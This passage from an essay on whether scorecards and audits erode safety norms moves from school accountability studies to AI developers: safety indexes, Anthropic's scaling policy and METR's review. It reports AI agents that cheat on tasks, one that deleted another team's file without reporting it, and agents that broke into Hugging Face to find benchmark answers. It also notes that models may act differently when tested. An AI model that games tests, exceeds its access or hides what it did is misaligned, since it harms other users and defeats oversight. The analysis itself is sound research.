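This can explain only some of the losses. Wales dropped its tests for 14-year-olds in 2006, which affected only the pupils who took GCSEs in 2008. The largest losses were among pupils who took GCSEs in 2005, 2006 and 2007, and they had sat the tests at 14, like their English counterparts.

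The objection is stronger against the evidence from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Wales fell further behind England in PISA between 2006 and 2009. Burgess cites this as a sign that the lost GCSE grades reflected a real loss of learning, since schools can't coach pupils for PISA. But the Welsh pupils who took it in 2009 had not taken the tests at 14. Wales also had no separate PISA results from before 2001, so PISA can't show whether the gap opened when the tables ended.

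Primary schools provide another check. Wales had never published league tables for them, so if the new government's other policies had been damaging Welsh education, Welsh primary schools should have fallen behind English ones too. Instead they appeared to gain on them, although the Welsh figures came to rely on teachers' own assessments, which may not be comparable.

League tables probably did raise exam results, particularly in weaker schools. This is evidence against the third premise for the work that the tables measured, but it is much weaker evidence about crowding out. The tables had been running for nine years when Wales abolished them, and they could have weakened teachers' own standards during that time. If so, results would have suffered once the pressure stopped. But results would also have suffered if the tables had only made teachers work harder on exams, without changing how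 much they cared.

To separate the two, researchers would need to know how Welsh teachers behaved before 1992 and what happened to the parts of teaching that exams don't cover. Burgess and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show any effect on schools' broader aims or on teachers' motivation and morale. They found that the ranked measure, five good GCSEs, suffered about as much as average points, relative to the normal variation between schools. If English schools had only been gaming the ranked measure, their lead over Welsh schools should have grown more on that measure than on average points. But both measures come from the same exams, so neither can show whether Welsh teachers used their freedom to teach something else well.

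### American tests with penalties attached

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002, required American states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from about age 8 to 14. States had to judge whether each school was making adequate progress. Schools that received federal money for poor pupils and repeatedly fell short faced increasingly severe penalties, up to having their staff replaced.

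About 30 states already had similar systems, so the law changed less for them. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, Dee and Jacob (2010) compared changes in test scores in those states with changes in states that had not penalised schools before, allowing for the two groups' different earlier trends. They used scores from a national test taken by a random sample of pupils. Teachers have no reason to coach for this test because it has no consequences for schools.

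By 2007, the law had raised mathematics scores in fourth grade (ages 9 to 10) by 0.23 standard deviations. The share of those pupils who reached a basic level rose by 10 percentage points, from 64 percent. The gain in eighth grade was 0.10 standard deviations and could have been due to chance, and reading showed no consistent improvement in either grade.

Teachers also moved time from science and social studies to the tested subjects, above all to reading. This looks like effort substitution, and it seems not to have been worthwhile, since reading received the most extra time but improved little. Teachers also reported better attendance, punctuality and intellectual interest among pupils, which doesn't suggest that the tests had made schools joyless. School districts spent about $570 more per pupil because of the law, so the mathematics gains may not be due entirely to pressure.

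Earlier research by Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond, which Dee and Jacob describe, compared states that only published schools' results with states that could also penalise schools for poor ones. Scores rose significantly faster only where there could be penalties. The AI Safety Index resembles the publication-only systems. The Welsh study suggests that publication can raise results without such penalties, but English and Welsh schools that lost pupils also lost funding, so publication there was never entirely free of consequences.

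### Pupils near the pass mark

A school that is judged by its pass rate gains nothing from helping a pupil who will pass anyway or one who is certain to fail. Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach found that after No Child Left Behind, Chicago pupils near the pass mark improved while the results of the weakest stayed the same or fell. Dee and Jacob found no such harm in national data, where mathematics gains were similar for strong and weak pupils. The neglect may have been local, or improvements elsewhere in the country may have concealed it.

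England tried to remove the incentive. Its main measure for secondary schools had been the share of pupils with five good GCSEs including English and mathematics, which made the border between a C and a D unusually important. From 2016, the government prioritised Progress 8, which averages the progress of all a school's pupils since age 11. Burgess and Thomson, in *School accountability and fairness*, found that pupils below the old borderline then gained 0.06 standard deviations relative to those on it, and pupils above it gained 0.01. They call the results supportive but not conclusive, partly because schools knew about the change well before it took effect. A survey of more than 400 school leaders and teachers suggested a general move from extra sessions for borderline pupils towards help for anyone falling behind.

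Letter grades for AI developers, like a pass mark, reflect only improvements that cross a threshold. OpenAI narrowly missed a C+ in the latest AI Safety Index, so a small, easy change would have raised its grade, while a much larger improvement at Mistral might have left it with an F. Publishing the score next to the letter, as the institute does, helps only if readers look at it.

### Cheating in Chicago

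Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, obtained every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on a yearly standardised test between 1993 and 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and barely rose the next, and whose answers formed strange patterns. For example, several pupils might have the same run of correct answers, or a pupil might get hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

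Either sign can occur by chance, so they estimated how often both would occur together if nobody cheated. Suppose that, without cheating, 5 percent of 10,000 classes would show a suspicious jump, 5 percent would show suspicious answers, and the two are unrelated. Then about 25 classes would show both. If 135 classes actually do, roughly 110 have probably cheated.

On this basis, teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year. When Jacob and Levitt assigned pupils to imaginary classes at random, the method found almost no cheating, which suggests that it was not mistaking coincidences for cheating. But when they changed six answers themselves, on random questions, for half the pupils in a class, it caught little more than a third of the cases.

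New leadership took over Chicago's schools in 1996, put schools with low reading scores on probation and made some pupils repeat a year if they scored too low. Cheating then rose sharply in classes with many weak pupils, but not in other classes. This is good evidence that pressure increased cheating, but it isn't clear evidence that teachers' norms had decayed, because a teacher may feel ashamed of altering answers and still do it, perhaps to spare her pupils from repeating a year. Some cheating also predated the new rules.

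According to The Chicago Reporter, an earlier version of the research estimated that cheating occurred in about 2 percent of classrooms and explained no more than a tenth of the city's score gains. Some of the remaining gains probably came from teachers preparing pupils for one particular exam, which broke no rule, rather than from broader learning. Dee and Jacob note that younger Chicago pupils made no similar gains on a low-stakes state test.

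### Adult lives in Texas

Test scores matter less than how pupils fare later in life. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, by Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, follows 887,713 Texans who started high school in the 1990s into adulthood. Texas rated each high school by pass rates on a tenth-grade exam. To avoid the lowest rating, "Low-Performing", a school needed 25 percent of pupils to pass in 1995, and that threshold rose 5 points a year, to 50 percent in 2000. The threshold for a higher rating, "Recognized", rose from 70 to 80 percent. A school could therefore be safe one year and at risk the next, so the economists compared pupils from the same school in safe and risky years.

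The effects on weak pupils, meaning those who had failed an exam in eighth grade, depended on which rating was at stake.

| Effect on weak pupils | School at risk of "Low-Performing" | School within reach of "Recognized" |
|---|---|---|
| Ever attended a four-year college | +1.9 percentage points | −1.8 percentage points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | +1.3 percentage points | −0.7 percentage points |
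| Yearly earnings at age 25 | +$298 | −$748 |

Deming and colleagues think that schools chose the easiest way to get the rating they wanted. Pupils in special education did not count towards the pass rate, so a school could raise its rate by moving weak pupils there. In schools within reach of a "Recognized" rating, the chance that a weak pupil would be newly placed in special education rose by 2.4 percentage points, to more than double the usual rate.

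Schools near the lower threshold rarely did this because they would have had to remove many more pupils. The average year group had 114 pupils in schools near the higher threshold and 212 in schools near the lower one. If 88 of the 114 pass, or 77 percent, the school can reach 80 percent by removing four pupils who would fail, since 88/110 = 0.80. If 85 of the 212 pass, or 40 percent, the larger school would have to remove 42 pupils to reach 50 percent. Teaching them mathematics is more practical, and pupils in those schools did complete more mathematics courses, including some well beyond the level of the exam.

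The study compares more and less pressure within one system, so it can't show whether Texas would have been better off without ratings. Nor did it measure teachers' motivation. But the harm it found was to people's education and earnings, and a rise in the school's rating would have hidden that harm. Like the Welsh study, it suggests that scoring does the most good where performance is worst. Organisations that are already doing fairly well may be able to reach the next grade easily by changing what is counted.

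### From one word to a report card

England holds its schools to account through inspections as well as exam tables. Until 2024, inspectors from Ofsted, the national inspectorate, gave each state school an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate.

In November 2022, Ofsted inspected Caversham Primary School in Reading and lowered its grade from outstanding to inadequate. The inspectors judged most areas to be good, but failings in safeguarding, the arrangements for protecting children from harm, determined the overall grade. Ruth Perry, the head teacher, took her own life in January 2023, before Ofsted published the report. In December 2023, the coroner, Heidi Connor, concluded that the inspection had contributed to Perry's death.

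A single case can't show how often inspection causes serious distress, and the coroner criticised how the inspectors conducted the visit as well as the grade. But it does show a harm that exam results don't measure. Burgess recognises the same gap in the Welsh research, where ending the tables may have improved teachers' wellbeing but nobody measured whether it did. Distress is also different from crowding out, because a head teacher who is devastated by a bad grade may care about her school more than anyone. But fear of such a grade gives other heads a reason to conceal problems from inspectors, which would weaken a norm of honest reporting.

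The government ended overall grades for state schools in September 2024, but inspectors still graded the separate areas for another year. In November 2025, Ofsted began issuing report cards, which grade areas such as inclusion, achievement, and attendance and behaviour on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional". Inspectors now judge safeguarding separately, as either met or not met.

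There is little evidence on the change. Before the launch, Ofsted commissioned an assessment from Sinéad Mc Brearty, who runs the charity Education Support. She warned that the new system did not reduce the pressure on school leaders to get a good result, but this was a forecast based on the design and on what staff expected. Any effect on pupils will take years to appear in exam results and will be hard to isolate because every state school in England changed systems at about the same time.

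The case for a profile of several grades therefore rests mainly on logic. A single grade needs a rule for combining different kinds of performance, and any such rule hides some information. At Caversham, the weakest area decided the grade, so parents who saw only the word "inadequate" could not tell that the teaching was good. The AI Safety Index averages its six domains, so a high grade in one can hide a low grade in another. If a company with a C in everything fell to an F in existential safety and rose to an A in information sharing, its average would stay at 2.0. A developer could thus make up for neglecting extreme risks by publishing more documents. A profile would show both changes.

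A profile may also make a bad result easier to act on, because staff can see which part of their work the grader criticised. But it gives people more grades to worry about, and it does nothing for work that no grade covers.

Readers can also reduce a profile to a single measure. The British government published several measures for each secondary school, but newspapers still ranked schools on only one of them. The Future of Life Institute gives each AI developer six domain grades and an overall grade, so a headline can easily report only the overall grade.

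## What scoring has measured and changed at AI developers

No government has withdrawn grades from some AI developers while similar ones kept theirs, as Wales did with its schools. Researchers testing the third premise on these companies have to rely on four editions of the AI Safety Index, a few policy changes that each have several possible causes, and one long account by someone who worked on a safety framework inside a company.

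### What a company must do to score higher

A company can raise its grade on an indicator by publishing or signing something, by getting better test results, or by changing its conduct. The table sorts the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition on that basis. Some classifications are debatable. For example, the table counts published safety research as conduct because someone has to do the research first.

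| Domain | Documents, signatures and statements | Test results | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Current harms | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Governance and accountability | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 4 | 16 |

If reviewers weighted the indicators equally within each domain, about 49 percent of the overall grade would depend on documents, 43 percent on conduct and 7 percent on test results.

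Some of the documents matter a good deal. For example, a framework that names the person who can stop a launch gives a worried engineer someone to go to. Others take an afternoon to complete. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. A company could reject that policy and still test its models with great care.

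The evidence on conduct also comes mostly from documents. A trial that measures how much a model helps people cause harm counts as conduct, but reviewers usually learn about it from the company that ran it.

### Safety benchmarks and general ability

Benchmarks don't depend on a company's word in the same way, but it isn't always clear what they measure. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues published *Safetywashing*, a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They gave each of several dozen language models a capability score, based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and checked how closely those scores correlated with the models' results on safety benchmarks. For many of the benchmarks, the correlation was strong.

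If the correlation between capability and a safety benchmark is 0.9, capability accounts for 81 percent (0.9 squared) of the variance in models' safety scores. Anything developers did specifically for safety can account for at most the other 19 percent. A developer could rise in the ranking by training a larger model, which it was going to do anyway, without adding or cutting any safety work.

A benchmark like this may still be useful, because a more capable model may be better at spotting a disguised request for a weapon. But it also contains more information about weapons, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the public is safer.

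The models in that study are now obsolete, and benchmark saturation has become a more pressing problem. Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that leading models increasingly score close to the maximum on AI benchmarks, and that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report. Once every leading model does well on a safety benchmark, the benchmark can't separate careful developers from careless ones. The Future of Life Institute treats benchmark results as a minimum and lists harms they miss, including self-harm linked to chatbots and damage to education.

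### How often AI agents cheat

Newer tests record what AI agents do while they work for a user. One example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the model cheated.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this.

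| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario only five times, so the gap between OpenAI's two models could easily be chance. The gaps between Google DeepMind's models are far too large to be chance. A single grade for the company would hide these gaps, which a customer choosing a model needs to know about.

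Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. A developer can still train its models not to cheat in general, but that is an improvement, not gaming, if it carries over to real work. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

OpenAI ranked first even though its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July while looking for the answers to a benchmark. Perhaps the embarrassment led the company to fix the problem. The tracker didn't exist yet, so it can't have been the reason. The tracker measures how models behave, which is a product of a company's safety work, so a low cheating rate is weak evidence that an engineer at the company would feel able to report a flawed test.

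Small percentages on such trackers can be falsely reassuring. Gray Swan estimates that an attacker has a 2.9 percent chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards on biological weapons in one attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 24 of them would have about even odds of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.971²⁴ ≈ 0.51). Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual odds could be higher or lower.

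### Grades since 2024

The Future of Life Institute published its first index in late 2024, covering six companies, and followed it with editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Seven companies appear in both July editions.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
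| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.47 | +0.07 |

Six of the seven companies scored higher, but none by as much as one step on the letter scale, and the average hardly moved. The institute also changed what it measured, dropping two tests of how well models resist attack and adding indicators on serious incidents and military use, plus three on voluntary pledges. Only four reviewers served on both panels. A rise of a quarter of a point could come from any of these changes in indicators or reviewers.

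The domain grades allow a rough check for effort substitution. If companies had polished their documents at the expense of other safety work, grades should have risen in domains graded mostly on documents and fallen in those that depend on conduct.

| Domain | Companies whose grade rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Current harms | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety frameworks | 5 | 1 | 1 |
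| Existential safety | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Information sharing | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Grades for safety frameworks, where every indicator concerns a document, improved most often. But grades for information sharing, which also depend mostly on documents, fell at four companies, including the top three. Grades for risk assessment depend mostly on conduct, and none fell. The fall in grades for current harms may partly reflect the new indicators on incidents and military use. Overall, the grades don't fit the pattern, although they could not reveal neglect of work that the index never covered.

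### What companies improved, and why

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published new or updated safety frameworks that were longer and more detailed, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

The scorecard is probably not the main reason companies have published and updated safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, more than a year before the first index, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The institute links the recent updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Z.ai's grade for frameworks rose from an F to a D- although the company had published no framework. The institute says the grade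 largely reflects Chinese regulation.

The case for the scorecard is stronger on whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its full policy, and had done so after journalists revealed restrictive clauses in it. The institute urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs in full. In February 2026, Anthropic released to staff an updated policy on reporting breaches of its framework and on protection from retaliation, and it posted the policy publicly in March (Anthropic, 2026).

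California's whistleblower rules, in force since January, gave Anthropic a reason to improve the policy but less reason to publish it, so the institute's advice may have played a part. OpenAI's earlier decision was evidently a response to the press.

Replies to the institute's survey are less clearly a success. Max Tegmark told Axios that there was little or no interest in taking part at first, that more than half of the companies now do, and that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". But five of eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine answered for the next one. xAI, which had always replied before, did not reply to the later survey, so at least one company that had not answered in December must have done so this time. Because answering earns credit in the index, a reply shows that a company cares about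 its grade, which is less than Tegmark's comment that "they care" suggests.

### Advice on raising a grade

The July 2025 edition lists ways for each company to improve its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Publishing a whistleblowing policy fits this description, but other items don't, such as rebuilding OpenAI's lost safety team capacity or significantly increasing Meta's investment in safety research. The Future of Life Institute's web page for the 2026 edition uses the same phrase above a list that includes building a substantial safety team at xAI. The full report calls the same items "key recommendations", so the phrase on the web page may be left over from the year before.

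Advice framed this way encourages companies to look for the easiest way to gain points. The companies with the worst grades also mostly ignored the advice, which is a flaw if the aim is reputational pressure. In 2025 the institute told Zhipu AI to publish the safety framework it had promised at an international summit in Seoul, and told DeepSeek to write one. Neither had published one a year later. The institute also told xAI to strengthen its draft framework, but xAI's grade in that domain fell from a D+ to a D.

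New York's worst-rated hospitals did act, but they also faced inspectors and probation, and an F from a non-profit brings nothing comparable. Chinese companies may also have less to fear from an F. The institute acknowledged in 2025 that it was scoring them on norms of self-governance and disclosure that are much less prominent in Chinese business.

### Promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on their own promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted word for word from the text. A company got a point for an indicator if it had published enough evidence by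 the end of 2024 that it was doing what it promised.

Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76 percent. Two people guessing at random would have agreed on about half. The whole team discussed and settled the rest. The researchers blame many of the disagreements on vague promises, such as to "advance privacy".

The companies scored an average of 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on AI safety, averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 39 percent. The average score for protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

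The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92 percent. Many companies got those points automatically because they made no models that produce either. The seven companies that made such models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

One indicator comes close to measuring safety culture. Companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, and Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that such a team existed and had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, so OpenAI got the highest total score without it. A company can evidently do very well on a list of safety promises without showing that its safety staff have any power.

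The scores measure disclosure more than behaviour. A company that protects its models well may score low because it has good reasons not to say how. The scores can also overstate good behaviour, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for positive steps even if a company also did things that worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

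Wang and colleagues also scored each company only once, so the results can't show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent and the next eight averaged 43 percent, but the researchers suspect that the promises were a better fit for the first group's existing practices.

### Anthropic gives up its pause pledge

While companies were adding to their frameworks, four of them weakened or removed their most demanding promise, the pledge to pause. Anthropic's decision is the best documented.

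The original version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections each would require. If a model was about to reach a level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause its development and release. A footnote allowed exceptions, and a 2024 revision broadened them to include cases where a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent protections.

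On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer implies that the company will pause. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned some stricter future ones into recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding.

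Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused and others didn't, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund accept that this is a real problem. They disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

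*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes the company as abandoning many of its previous commitments. Another post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the change. One commenter on that post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, and another says people made career decisions because of the promise. If so, Anthropic may have lost the trust of the kind of people who sustain a safety norm, although the post's writer replied that he had seen few specific examples.

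The grades hardly reflected any of this. Reviewers sharply criticised the retreat, and the institute recommends reversing it, yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from a C in July 2025 to a B- in July 2026. The rise may reflect different graders, because the non-profit SaferAI had analysed this domain for the earlier edition, while the panel did all the scoring for the later one. But a company that cared only about its grade would have learned that it could drop the pledge without being marked down.

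### Holden Karnofsky's account

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a rare description of how fixed requirements affected people inside an AI developer. Holden Karnofsky helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 and led the revision of Anthropic's version. He has obvious reasons to defend the revision, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president. But he also credits the old policy with real achievements, and some of what he reports doesn't flatter the company.

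He thinks the old policy made Anthropic's models considerably harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized filters that block such requests largely because the policy required them. Getting the filters to work also took help from people across the company, many of whom had other priorities and their own views of what was dangerous. A public goal backed by leadership settled the argument. Later, when someone proposed loosening the filters, colleagues pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next published report. The requirement strengthened the position of people who cared about safety, as defenders of scorecards would predict.

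Karnofsky's account of security is more mixed. The policy led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent measures, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model. He considers these limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company underinvested in what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that would protect it against a wider range of threats. He also says that the work the policy created often fell to the most safety-minded staff and risked diverting them from what should have been their top priorities, which is a form of effort substitution.

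Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next level of capability within two years. The policy would then have required protection against government-backed hackers, which Karnofsky believes the company could not have achieved in time without stopping or severely restricting its work. Staff therefore knew that one finding about a model could do the company enormous damage. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

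Anthropic's public log contains a case where the pressure could have affected a finding. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. An outsider can't tell whether the pressure affected the finding. In Anthropic's favour, it still published a report on the model's risk of sabotage, which was much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required.

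Anthropic was in a similar position to an English ambulance trust that would lose its stars if it reported its true response times. Both judged their own performance and suffered the consequences of a bad result. But Anthropic imposed those consequences on itself, and they were far heavier than any that follow from a grade in the AI Safety Index. Karnofsky's testimony is therefore much better evidence about strict compliance checklists than about scorecards.

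An earlier episode suggests that even mild requirements can affect the quality of testing. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and said the delay had allowed staff to do them better. To avoid rushed work, it then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out what a model can do, an omission like the missing search tool at Harrow. Unlike Harrow's engineer, who ticked the box and said nothing, Anthropic published the flaw, which is modest evidence that its norm of honest reporting had survived a year under the policy.

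Karnofsky's account also suggests that unrealistic commitments do the most harm at companies where many people are trying hard to reduce risk, because they distort those people's planning and judgement. He argues that the same commitment does almost nothing at a company that made it only to look good, where executives will drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

The Future of Life Institute draws nearly the opposite lesson and wants Anthropic to restore the pause pledge and replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones, since a company can interpret a vague threshold however it likes. A precise threshold leaves less room for convenient interpretation, but the company still has an incentive to choose a test on which its model will stay below the threshold.

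Anthropic's new roadmap relies on milder pressure. If the company misses a goal, Karnofsky expects public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and consequences in performance reviews. Using performance reviews makes the roadmap more like the experiments in which personal incentives reduced people's effort to what the incentive required. By 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic had met two of its goals by launching some ambitious research projects and completing an internal report. Both goals are easy to tick off, but Anthropic then replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, as one would hope if its staff cared about more than ticking boxes.

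### Looking for crowding out

Almost all of these changes could have happened without anyone ceasing to care about safety. Law explains the fuller frameworks better than a change in motivation does. The neglected security work fits effort substitution. The pressure over thresholds tempted people to game a measure, and they disliked being tempted. xAI's decline fits none of the theories well, because there is little sign that it had a strong safety culture to begin with.

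Competition gave companies enough reason to drop their pause pledges, and it affected both Anthropic, at the top of the table, and Meta, much lower down. The dropped pledges are the most tempting example of crowding out, because a company that gives up a burdensome promise may seem to care less about safety. But scoring would be responsible only if it had made executives less willing to accept the disadvantages of pausing, and no one has offered evidence that it did.

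Karnofsky comes closest to describing crowding out when he warns about backlash. He says that if a policy demands a lot of work for a small gain in safety, many people may come to dislike such policies "and safety generally". They would then be less motivated, and this could extend to work the policy doesn't cover. He presents this as a risk and doesn't say that it happened at Anthropic.

Anthropic withdrew some of its requirements in February 2026, which could in principle have provided a test for crowding out. If the neglected security work stayed neglected, that would be a sign of crowding out. But the new roadmap includes some of that work among its public goals, so if the work recovers, the reason may simply be that Anthropic has started to measure it.

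## How to hold AI developers to account without weakening their safety norms

A developer can raise its scorecard grade by publishing a document, and it has a reason to avoid any finding that would be too damaging. Other industries have faced both problems and have tried inspections, peer ratings, blame-free reporting, and penalties that grow with each offence. The evidence on these measures comes mostly from nuclear power, oil and aviation, but there is also a short record of outside reviews at AI developers.

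### Scores that lead to an inspection

A grader can treat a bad score as a reason to look more closely, as Bevan and Hood recommend for "tin opener" indicators. Someone then has to investigate inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors who would see confidential information and check whether developers' safety claims are true. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it allocates computing power and who makes safety decisions.

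The proposal has four levels of assurance. At higher levels, auditors see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors see of the organisation | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Written statements, an organisation chart, interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | Decision records, past incidents, interviews across several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and long-running concealment |
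| 3, high | Several years | Any decision, and any relevant member of staff | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with several separate teams and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits as a minimum for leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They estimate, very roughly, that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 would cost $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year.

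Level 2 works best against ritual compliance. A level 1 auditor would probably have missed the problem at Harrow. Level 2 auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, which would have revealed that the search tool was off. They also interview staff to learn how people make decisions in practice, and someone might have mentioned the colleague who lost her team after delaying a launch.

An inspection may also feel less controlling than a grade, because an auditor can ask an engineer what worries her instead of holding her to a fixed list. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were proud of their work with outside auditors, but they are a small and unusual sample. Auditors can also be mechanical, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise, particularly if the industry has to train many auditors quickly. They want a separate body to oversee auditors,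 and they want auditors to be paid in ways that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, worries more basically in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people are talking about audits before the science is ready. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, so an auditor can confirm that a company ran its test without knowing whether the test detects the danger. This limits what an audit can establish about a model, but it matters less for safety culture, because auditors can already find out whether a company answered an engineer's objection before a launch.

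### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has since carried out a review that resembles level 2 in its length and interviews. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

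METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprising if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The review's value for accountability is clearest in what it revealed about an earlier document. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),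 METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A scorecard reviewer with only the published report could not have discovered any of this.

The public still can't check the result. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who fears a race, but Anthropic itself decided which evidence the concern covered. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe and to say where its conclusions depended on them.

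Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable. This check would have been the most relevant to safety culture, since a budget shows what a company gives up for safety. Bot Mutiny mentions two further pressures on the evaluators' independence. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

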